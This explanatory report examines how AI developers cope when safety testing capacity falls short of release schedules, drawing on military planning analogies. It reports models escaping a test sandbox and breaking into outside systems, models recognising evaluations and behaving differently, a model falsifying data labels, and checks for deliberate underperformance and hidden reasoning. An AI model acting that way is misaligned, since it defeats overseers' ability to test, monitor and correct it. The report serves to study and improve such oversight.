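# How organisations respond when safety-assurance capacity falls short of deployment demands

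## What safety assurance is and how it falls short

Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and drug companies have done this for decades. Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, began doing it recently. Before releasing a model, they try to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it does things nobody asked for, and whether its safeguards work.

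Safety assurance takes people, time, computing power, access to the model and workable methods, which together make up an organisation's assurance capacity. An organisation has a shortfall when a planned release needs more assurance than this capacity can produce. It is then largely free to choose whether to wait, release to fewer people or with tighter restrictions, find more capacity, or go ahead with some risks untested. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law yet required AI companies to submit their models to outside testers in September 2026. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside testing to large developers but does not require it.

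### From training to release

A developer trains a model over weeks or months by adjusting its internal values, first so that it predicts text and later so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. The developer saves intermediate versions, which staff can test while training continues. During training, staff and automated systems also begin monitoring the model's activity to detect and stop harm. Much of what they read is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI monitors its models both in training and in internal use, and also uses fixed tests and automated agents that look for misbehaviour. Monitoring provides evidence only about what a model did in situations that came up.

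Evaluations fill some of that gap. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of virology questions or a simulated network to break into. When testing what a model can do, testers often want a version without safeguards, because they are looking for the worst it could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside biology and cybersecurity testers versions both with and without safety measures. Success at a dangerous task is good evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because a better prompt, better tools or more attempts might have worked. With tests of what a model tends to do, it is also hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control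 over AI, told NPR. Mallen still thought the findings could mean a lot, and cited fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

Developers tie their own rules to these results through safety frameworks, which set out publicly which risks the developer tests for and what it does about them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks call for a capability evaluation before the developer adds safeguards, and afterwards for an analysis of the residual risk (the risk that remains) or a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough. In 2025 several developers applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that more testing would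 show that their models had crossed a threshold.

Internal deployment usually comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model. The public may wait much longer. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and found that the models open to most Anthropic employees were on average ahead of the public ones from late February to late September 2026.

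Before release, the developer also adds and tests safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Red-teamers deliberately try to make these safeguards fail, using role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if they find none, different testers or more time might still reveal one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing misuse but still open to some attacks, and users can sometimes get a harmful answer by splitting a request into small steps. Once the model is public, monitoring real users can reveal misuse that no tester imagined, but only after it has begun.

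### Five resources, five kinds of shortage

People to evaluate AI safety are scarce both outside and inside the companies. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, told NPR that the whole field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that developers need technical and legal precautions to let outsiders in safely, and that the staff who know how to set these up may not have time.

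External testers may not have time to finish a single evaluation before a launch. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. One run of METR's best-known test takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people must check suspicious results by hand, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

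Even a free test costs money to run, because it uses computing power. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the site of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, puts the cost of running nine models once through nine tests at about $40,000. The tests measured general abilities such as coding and web browsing, but safety tests that require a model to carry out long tasks have the same cost structure.

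Even an evaluator who has everything else they need can be limited by access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send requests and read the answers but cannot see the model's internals. They rarely assess safeguards or the controls around the model. Even with extra weeks to send requests, they could not find out whether the company's own monitoring works.

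Finally, assurance methods can fail or be missing. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned that monitoring chains of thought was becoming less effective at checking whether models follow their users' intentions.

### Shortages that money cures and shortages that it does not

A developer short of people, time, computing power or access can get more evidence by hiring, waiting, paying or signing an agreement. A missing method is a different problem. One way to tell the two apart is to consider what doubling the budget and schedule would achieve. It would pay for the nine-test comparison's missing repeat runs, but if the system being tested can tell a test from real use, the evaluator would get twice as many results of the same doubtful value.

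OpenAI says that its newer models can often recognise a test, and a model that does so may give the expected answer instead of behaving as it would in daily use. Dan Selsam, a researcher at the company, wrote in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe that nobody is watching. Developers can partly address this with ordinary labour, by building test environments with realistic data and tool responses that give a model fewer clues. But nobody can say how much realism is enough, and a better model may need fewer clues.

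METR's test falls between the two. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2026 METR (2026) reported that even its enlarged collection of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning the strongest models solved almost everything in it. By May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The remedy is longer tasks, and more money helps to produce them, but only slowly. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most tasks so that it knows how long each one takes. Each attempt at a week-long task takes a week of someone's time, and a reliable estimate needs several attempts.

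Which response makes sense depends on whether the developer lacks time or a method. Waiting two months solves a shortage of time, but it won't help a developer who lacks a method unless someone uses those months to invent one.

### Why demand outruns supply

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI responded that it still put safety first, and pointed to automated tools and to tests on nearly final versions. This response is partly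 convincing, because automation can make testing faster without making it worse. However, The Decoder noted that the people involved also described the testing as less thorough and short of resources.

Fifteen months later the complaint had spread well beyond one company. In July 2026 testers told the news site Axios that they had far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that researchers often shared a connection to a model with other testers. The connection capped the number of requests, so they quickly hit the limit and could not run large tests before the launch. Good benchmarks, the standard problem sets on which testers compare models, were becoming too expensive to build and run. Axios did not name some of these testers, but two months later NPR got similar accounts on the record,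 and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had given it fewer days than agreed.

The number of models is part of the explanation. METR added measurements for three OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, in under ten weeks in early 2026. By its May update it had not added any for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or xAI's Grok 4.3, and it warned that its limited capacity might force it to skip some releases. Developers also change models that are already on the market, and *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that they frequently do so without giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment.

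Each new model also tends to need a longer test than the last. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, could do tasks that take a person 40 minutes; METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Older tests become less useful as models improve, because once every model scores 95%, evaluators can no longer use the score to tell a dangerous model from a merely capable one.

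Longer tests cost more, and testers have few ways to reduce the cost. The Hugging Face article reports that, for fixed lists of questions, researchers have cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For tests of multi-step tasks, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. For tests in which the model must train another model, no general shortcut exists. These savings preserve only the ranking, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether that model has crossed a safety threshold.

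Repeating tests raises the cost further. On one test of customer-service tasks, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured as consistent success across eight runs, so a single run is a poor measure of a model's dependability. Running the $40,000 comparison eight times would cost about $320,000. Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

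Competition keeps testing schedules tight. The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Rising demand for testing would ordinarily raise its price and attract more testers with better terms, but the public, who would gain most from longer tests, do not buy them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside testing typically happens when a company opts in or commissions and pays for it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to maintain good relations with the companies, and he attributed the short testing windows and limited access to that dependence.

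### Harm before the release date

AI models can be dangerous before they launch, so testing them in the last weeks before launch can be too late. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, and describes unauthorised internet access by its models during training as early as May. A rule requiring thorough testing before public release would not have covered the research model.

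In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aircraft falling on bystanders during a test flight. The comparison also fits the testers' position, because they remove a model's safeguards to learn the worst it can do, which makes the evaluation itself one of the riskier stages a model goes through.

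Internal deployment carries risks of its own. An employee could misuse an unrestricted version of a model, or an outsider could steal it. Models also write much of the code developers use to build the next generation, so a model with a hidden flaw could pass problems on to its successors. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers quoted by Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*, say that companies have often not deployed the public version's safeguards internally.

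Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, concluded that public release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. If they are right, the shortfall is larger than the number of days before launch suggests, because a developer also needs evidence before it continues a training run and before it gives its staff a model, and the same few specialists must supply it. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that on November 16, 2026 the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other groups, whose first assessments concern models in training and internal use. Apollo's share of that work falls to six people over four months.

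## Measuring the gap between the testing needed and the testing possible

Before a developer decides whether to wait, restrict a release or go ahead, it needs to know how large its shortfall is and which resource is missing. It can find out in five steps:

1. List the safety claims that the release depends on.
2. Write down the evidence that each claim needs, and how strong it must be.
3. Estimate the people, time, computing power, access and methods needed to produce that evidence.
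4. Count how much of each will be available before the planned date.
5. Subtract, one resource at a time.

A single total would hide shortages of particular resources, because spare computing power cannot make up for the lack of a virologist. If nobody has a workable method for testing a claim, the developer should record that in words, because the gap cannot be measured in extra days of testing.

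Anthropic published its first two steps for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* groups the evidence under the claims it is meant to support. METR (2026) reviewed the report and listed these claims, including that Anthropic found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that the model pursues consistently, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. The first claim depends on the second, so a developer with too little evidence about hiding also has weaker evidence about goals, even if it finished every test of them.

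Developers publish much less about the later steps, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with Opus 4.6, mentions several shortages. One test measured whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice before release. The model performed so far below its real ability that Anthropic lost confidence in the result, and the company had no other test ready. Checking the model's written reasoning for hidden messages required retraining the model, which was so expensive that Anthropic used an earlier version instead of the final one. Short of time, staff also had Opus 4.6 debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own results, though it did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

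Anthropic also ran out of tests that were hard enough. Low scores would have let the company easily rule out that the model could replace an entry-level AI researcher, but the model roughly reached the cutoffs. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job. The survey is useful evidence, but a developer following the five steps should still list the missing test as a shortfall.

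The next three examples are illustrations with invented workloads. They show how to turn a claim into an amount of work.

### Illustration 1: how many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model rarely gives dangerous help with a certain kind of request. It runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, each trial has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer then looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

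(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a developer runs 300 trials without a failure, it can rule out failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even that may not be enough for a popular product, since at 10 million sessions a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 100 failures daily.

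If the developer's testers can run 20,000 trials a day, they need 15 days to complete the 300,000 trials. If the launch is five days away, they can finish only 100,000, which would support a limit of 3 in 100,000. The developer is ten days short, and it can either delay the launch or keep the date and make a claim three times weaker. It should also allow time for a failed trial, because a single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the original claim then needs about 470,000 trials.

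The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but testers often run the same scenario several times. In Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6, about 770 starting instructions, each used three times, produced roughly 2,400 conversations. If a model always did the same thing when a scenario was repeated, 2,400 clean conversations would count as only 770 trials, and the limit would be about 0.4% instead of 0.13%.

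The trials must also be representative of real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes an experiment in which Apollo Research gave the model a simulated research task that involved labelling data. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, this puts the rate below about 1 in 6,700 at 95% confidence. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, it falsified labels 17 times, or about 1 in 590. A developer with only the first set of runs would have badly underestimated how often the model falsifies labels under a slightly different prompt.

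Finally, testers have to recognise a failure when they see one. Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities and had another model look for signs that Opus 4.6 was underperforming on purpose. A researcher reviewed the transcripts it flagged and found no explicit case. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of such cases, but if the check catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%. Anthropic warned that this kind of check could easily miss subtle underperformance that the model never mentions in its reasoning.

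### Illustration 2: how much reading a monitor creates

Suppose that a model has 10 million sessions a day and that an automated monitor flags 0.1% of them. Reviewers would receive 10,000 flags a day. At five minutes each, that would be about 830 hours of reading, or a full eight-hour day for 104 people. A developer with 40 reviewers would have 320 hours and be short by about 510 hours every day.

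Reviewers would spend nearly all of this reading on harmless sessions. If one session in a million is harmful, there are ten a day. A monitor that catches nine of them produces 10,000 flags a day, so about one flag in 1,100 is real. A reviewer who reads 96 flags a day would come across a real one about once every 12 working days, and would have to stay alert in between. The 40 reviewers, reading flags in random order, would get to only three or four of the nine. Making the monitor more sensitive could catch at most one more harmful session a day. The developer would gain more by reducing false alarms, provided this did not make the monitor miss more harmful sessions.

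If harm were 100 times as common, the same monitor would catch 900 of 1,000 harmful sessions, and about 8% of its flags would be correct. A developer judging a monitor therefore needs at least a rough idea of how common the harm is, as well as the monitor's catch rate.

OpenAI's figures for Astra suggest that a flag rate near 0.1% is realistic for serious misbehaviour. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with the new model, and its monitor raised 34 flags (0.063%) at the second-highest level of severity and none at the highest. OpenAI said that only false alarms and artificial cases built to test the monitor had ever triggered the highest level. Milder flags were far more common, at 13.6% of tasks. At that rate, 10 million sessions a day would produce nearly 1.4 million flags, and reading them would take about 14,000 people. The number of reviewers needed therefore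 depends heavily on which flags the developer decides a person must read.

### Illustration 3: what happens when a review team is nearly full

A developer's safety team can complete 10 reviews a month on average. Requests arrive at random, the reviews vary in length, and the team takes them one at a time in order. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a request to a finished review, in months, is:

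1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 8 requests a month, the average delay is half a month. With 9.5, it is two months. This 19% increase in workload quadruples the delay because a team with almost no slack cannot catch up after a busy week, and it cannot save the idle hours of a quiet week for later. On average, 4 reviews are waiting or under way in the first case and 19 in the second. Above 10 requests a month, the backlog grows without limit. At 12, it grows by about two reviews every month.

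At 9.5 requests a month, a product team that needs its review within a month would usually get it late, even though monthly totals would show no shortfall because the review team can handle 10. The developer should therefore compare waiting times with launch dates as well as workload with capacity. By the same arithmetic, a small increase in capacity is valuable when a team is nearly full. Completing 11 reviews a month instead of 10 would cut the average time at 9.5 requests from two months to about 20 days.

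The formula gives only a rough estimate. The two-month average would be about half as long if every review took exactly the same time, and longer if requests came in bunches, as they might when several products are due at the same conference.

### How long outside testers get

External evaluators can compare their testing time with a published benchmark. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most serious risks and test methods. The period covers designing or adapting the tests, fixing them, running them and analysing the results, and it applies to a developer's own testers as well as outside ones.

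Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, before releasing a model, developers covered by that chapter must submit a report that includes external evaluations. But a signatory may skip outside testing if the new model is similar to one already found safe enough, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

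Developers do not always publish how long testers had. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the periods given in system cards and METR's reports, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the results by hand. The table combines figures from developers' and evaluators' documents with quotations from that collection. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

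| Model and release | Outside tester | Documented period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release; length of access unknown | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access from 4 weeks before release | METR |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
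| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |

Only METR's access to GPT-5 clearly reaches the benchmark of 20 working days. Access began on July 10, 2025, which left 20 weekdays before the release on August 7, although METR's evaluation took three weeks. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark.

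The evidence is too limited to establish a steady decline from seven months to three days. The GPT-4 figure is not a period of access, METR had less time with o1-preview in 2024 than with GPT-5 a year later, and the testers were doing different jobs. Many models are missing because nobody published a figure. The table does show that short periods were common well before 2026, and that none of the later ones listed comes near 20 business days.

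A tester may also need fewer than 20 days if it can reuse its tests. AISI, for instance, used an existing set of tests on Astra and added a new set. But it could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra during multi-step tasks, and it said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. A statement like this is better evidence of a shortfall than the number of days, because it identifies the work that was not done.

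### Why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or work against them. Anthropic gave Apollo early versions of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and 26, 2026, less than two weeks before the release on February 5. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

Apollo therefore could not tell whether the model was behaving well only because it suspected it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it would learn little more without substantial further experiments, and that these would take a significant amount of time to develop. It gave no formal assessment. In a summary they wrote together and Anthropic published, Apollo and Anthropic said that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

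Some evidence supports Apollo's caution. Anthropic suppressed four patterns inside Opus 4.6 that it associated with recognising tests. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly because the model went along with harmful requests more often. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic's other explanation is that the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, and might do the same with real users.

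AISI's results also show that a model can mention tests less often and still recognise them well. In its trials, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. Yet when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, up from 72%.

Apollo lacked both the time to build tests that would be harder for the model to recognise and a method that was certain to work. In the fifth step of the procedure, Anthropic should count Apollo's contribution to the claim about misaligned goals as zero, even though an expert group had access to the model and found nothing alarming.

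Apollo faced a similar problem with Astra in September but handled it differently. It reported its results, but warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Apollo had limited time and the model often recognised tests. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples.

### What an access period leaves out

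Even an accurate count of testing days can mislead. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from April 2 to April 9, included a weekend, which left at most six working days. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists 15 days for METR's work, while METR wrote of three weeks. Both could be right if OpenAI counted working days. Testers also may not be able to work at full speed for the whole period. Apollo had high-volume access to Astra for only two of its three days.

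Outside testers may receive a different version of a model from the one the public gets. Anthropic found that some versions of Opus 4.6 saved during training did better on biology and others on hacking or working autonomously, so it used the highest score from any version in its assessment of dangerous abilities. AISI tested an early version and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. Without such a check, a developer cannot assume that outside results apply to the released model.

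Safeguards can change late as well. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified serious hacking "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). But AISI could not properly verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A developer that schedules testing right up to the launch leaves no time to fix what the testers find and retest it. The third step of the procedure should include time for both.

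Testers with the same number of days can also have very different access. By default, OpenAI gives them models meant for the public, with deeper access when an evaluation requires it. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 to compare how often the models noticed they were being tested. Sometimes outsiders review the developer's work instead of testing the model. For gpt-oss, which anyone can download, OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers because few groups had the resources to repeat the experiments. The reviewers' advice led to changes in the final tests, but those weeks were review time and can't be counted as outside testing.

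A long testing period also does not mean that the testers covered every important risk. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, the longest clearly documented access in the table, and used them to study what the model could do on its own. It did not assess the model's alignment, or whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that listed claims about those risks in the first step would have needed other evidence for them.

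## How military planners handle a shortage of resources

Once an organisation knows what it is short of, it has to decide what to do about its plan. Military planners face this problem constantly, because governments give them missions without guaranteeing enough ships, aircraft or trained people. The US armed forces set out a procedure for it in the December 2020 edition of *Joint Planning* (Joint Publication 5-0). *Joint Campaigning* (2026), a syllabus from the US Air Force's Air Command and Staff College, cites a newer edition from July 2025. That edition still has a plan-development stage, where the procedure belongs, though the details may have changed.

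### Planning continues while the gap is open

A combatant commander is a senior US officer responsible for a region of the world or for a function such as transport. The commander's staff continuously check for resource shortfalls while they turn a chosen approach into a detailed plan. The commander tries to resolve each shortfall by adjusting the plan or coordinating with other commanders. If that fails, the commander reports the shortfall, with an assessment of the risk, to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The Chairman and the heads of the armed services then look for a solution.

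The staff keep planning while they wait for an answer. If gaps remain when the plan is due, they finish it anyway and include a summary of what is missing and how that would affect the operation.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) gives the example of a seaport that handles too little cargo for a large force to arrive quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force has 60,000 tonnes of equipment and must be ready in 30 days, but the port can unload only 1,000 tonnes a day, so unloading would take 60 days. The planners could send engineers and cranes ahead to raise the rate to 1,500 tonnes a day, which would cut the time to 40 days. If they also sent 9,000 tonnes through a second port, the main port would need 34 days for the rest. The commander would report that the force will be complete four days late, and explain what an enemy could do in that time.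 Meanwhile, the staff would keep working on the other parts of the plan, such as fuel and medical care.

Writing a plan endangers nobody, and a finished plan lets a government see the consequences of a resource shortage. But it does not authorise anyone to carry it out. A US operation starts only when the president or the secretary of defense orders it, and they can read the list of shortages first.

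An AI developer could work in the same way, writing its announcements, preparing its servers and training its support staff before safety tests are finished, as long as somebody later makes a separate decision to release the model. If the release goes ahead on the planned date unless somebody objects, the developer still saves time but loses the protection that the separate decision provides in the military procedure.

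### Making the plan fit the resources

Planners also test whether a plan is worth pursuing. NATO staff check that each option is feasible with the time, space and resources likely to be available. They also check that it is acceptable, meaning that the likely gains are worth the expected losses, including casualties and harm to society. The option must also accomplish the mission, be complete, and differ enough from the alternatives. Staff must change or reject any option that fails a test, and should not present it to the commander. US planners apply very similar tests.

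A plan can be feasible without being acceptable. A developer may be able to release a model on Friday with half its tests unfinished, but whether the release is acceptable depends on what the missing tests might have found and who would be harmed.

NATO's doctrine bars planners from making an option pass simply by assuming that the missing resources will turn up. Assumptions must be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and planners must not use them to remove critical problems or to credit their own side with unrealistic abilities. The staff also treat each assumption as a possible source of risk and need an alternative plan if it turns out to be false. By the same standard, a developer with a gap in its tests could not assume that its monitoring will catch whatever the testers missed, unless it had evidence that the monitoring works.

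When resources are short everywhere, a commander can choose a main effort, the part of the operation that currently matters most, and concentrate resources there. The rest of the force gets less and takes on more risk. The commander can move the main effort as the operation develops. A developer taking this approach would finish the tests for the most serious harms first and openly accept less thorough testing for others. This is better than spreading testers so evenly that they finish no tests.

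A commander can also ask for more forces. In the US system, a combatant commander sends the request to the Joint Staff. The armed services say what they could supply and how that would affect their other commitments, and the secretary of defense decides. The secretary makes the decision because a ship sent to one region is usually taken from another, and the commander who wants it is badly placed to judge how much the other region needs it.

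AI testing has the same problem but no equivalent of the secretary of defense. When two developers want the same outside biology testers in the same week, nobody is responsible for deciding which model should get priority.

### What NATO adds

NATO has few forces of its own and relies on its member countries for the rest, so its planners may not get everything they ask for. Its doctrine states that decision-makers "must be informed of the risk of not adequately resourcing an operation". Planning staff who know that a force is too small therefore have a duty to tell commanders, rather than leave them to find out later.

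Early in planning, the staff work out what the mission requires, estimate the forces needed and compare them with those in the higher commander's directive. They report any significant imbalance to the commander as a possible risk to the operation. They do this before they can say how likely or serious the consequences are, because that depends on options they have not yet developed. They evaluate the risk later for each option.

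As the plan takes shape, NATO sends member countries a list of the forces it needs, and when and where it needs them. It separately lists the support that the whole theatre of operations needs. Because meeting these needs may take time, planners are supposed to look for interim solutions. They can start the detailed plan once the commander has submitted the overall concept to the next level up, but they cannot finalise it until the higher commander approves the concept. This lets someone outside the planning team object before the plan is complete.

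When commanders choose an option, they should explain why and state which risks they are accepting. This step is easy to skip under time pressure, but without it nobody can later tell whether a commander accepted a risk or never noticed it.

### Risk to mission and risk to force

US planners divide military risk into risk to mission and risk to force. Risk to mission is the chance and consequences of failing to achieve the military's objectives. Risk to force concerns whether the military can provide and sustain enough people and equipment. *Joint Planning* counts both current and future objectives, so a commander who wears out crews to meet current demand may be adding to future risk.

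Reducing the risk to a mission often increases the risk to the people carrying it out. A commander who sends a tired crew to sea lowers the risk of missing a patrol but raises the risk of an accident. Naming the two risks separately makes it harder to describe the patrol as simply "reducing risk".

When a commander is deciding whether a particular ship should sail, the terms "risk to mission" and "risk to force" make clear what the decision trades away. The Strategy Bridge's *Risk Hindered Decision Making*, which criticises the Joint Chiefs' manual on risk analysis, calls them "legacy terms or fallacies" that serve no purpose in strategic competition, but this is mainly an objection to using them for long rivalries between states.

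A developer that borrowed the two US categories, risk to mission and risk to force, would need to add harm to the public. Its risk to mission might be a late or failed product, and its risk to force might be exhausted safety staff. Neither covers a member of the public who is harmed by someone misusing the model. NATO planners consider harm to outsiders when they test whether an option is acceptable, but a developer that tracked only the US categories could leave out the people safety assurance is mostly meant to protect.

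### Greater risks need a more senior signature

The Pentagon has a more precise system for equipment hazards. Its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives each hazard one of four risk levels based on how severe an accident could be and how probable it is. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety* dates the current version to September 2023 and explains that a separate Defense Department instruction determines who can accept each level. The table shows the authorities the department set out in 2013, with examples based on the standard's definitions.

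| Risk level | Example of a hazard | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Could kill someone, and will probably occur at some time in the system's life | The top acquisition official of the service or agency |
| Serious | Could kill someone; unlikely, but possible | An executive at the level that oversees several programmes |
| Medium | Could kill someone, but so unlikely that it may never happen | The programme manager |
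| Low | Could cause a minor injury at some time in the system's life | The programme manager |

The official must accept the risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. For high and serious risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree, according to the standard as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. This gives a pilots' representative, for example, a say in whether pilots fly with a dangerous fault. Each acceptance covers a particular version of the system, used in a particular way. If accident reports or user feedback later show that the risk is higher than thought, someone has to accept the revised risk.

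The programme manager, who is also responsible for keeping the project on schedule, can accept a hazard that might kill someone if its probability is low enough. An organisation short of testing capacity has the least evidence for estimating that probability, so a manager who has tested very little could sincerely believe that a fault is improbable.

The standard specifies what happens when safety work on software is left unfinished. Engineers rate how critical a piece of software is by the severity of a possible accident and how much control the software has. For the most critical software, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. If they don't finish that work, the programme records a high risk, even if nobody has found a fault. The manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the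 risk, which must go to the top acquisition official.

The software rule is probably the most useful part of the military system for AI developers. Many of them treat an unfinished test as if it had found no problems. Under the rule, they would have to report an unfinished test of a dangerous ability to a senior executive as a high risk, even if nobody had proved that the model was dangerous.

### Releasing equipment before the work is finished

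The US Army sometimes issues equipment that has not met all its requirements. Army Regulation 770-3 normally requires a full release, for which officials confirm that the equipment is safe and suitable for its purpose, and that the Army can maintain and supply it. The regulation allows two exceptions.

Under a conditional release, the Army issues equipment that does not yet meet every requirement. The programme must list the unmet requirements and write a "get-well plan" describing how and when it will fix each problem, and with what funding. In the meantime, the units receiving the equipment must know its limits and follow any restrictions. For example, a unit might receive a vehicle before its repair manuals are complete and rely on the manufacturer's mechanics for repairs until then.

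An urgent release is for units that need equipment quickly for an operation. The Army can skip much of the usual process, but it still requires a safety assessment and tells the receiving commander about the known hazards and limits. The release clears the equipment only for that particular need, not for the whole Army.

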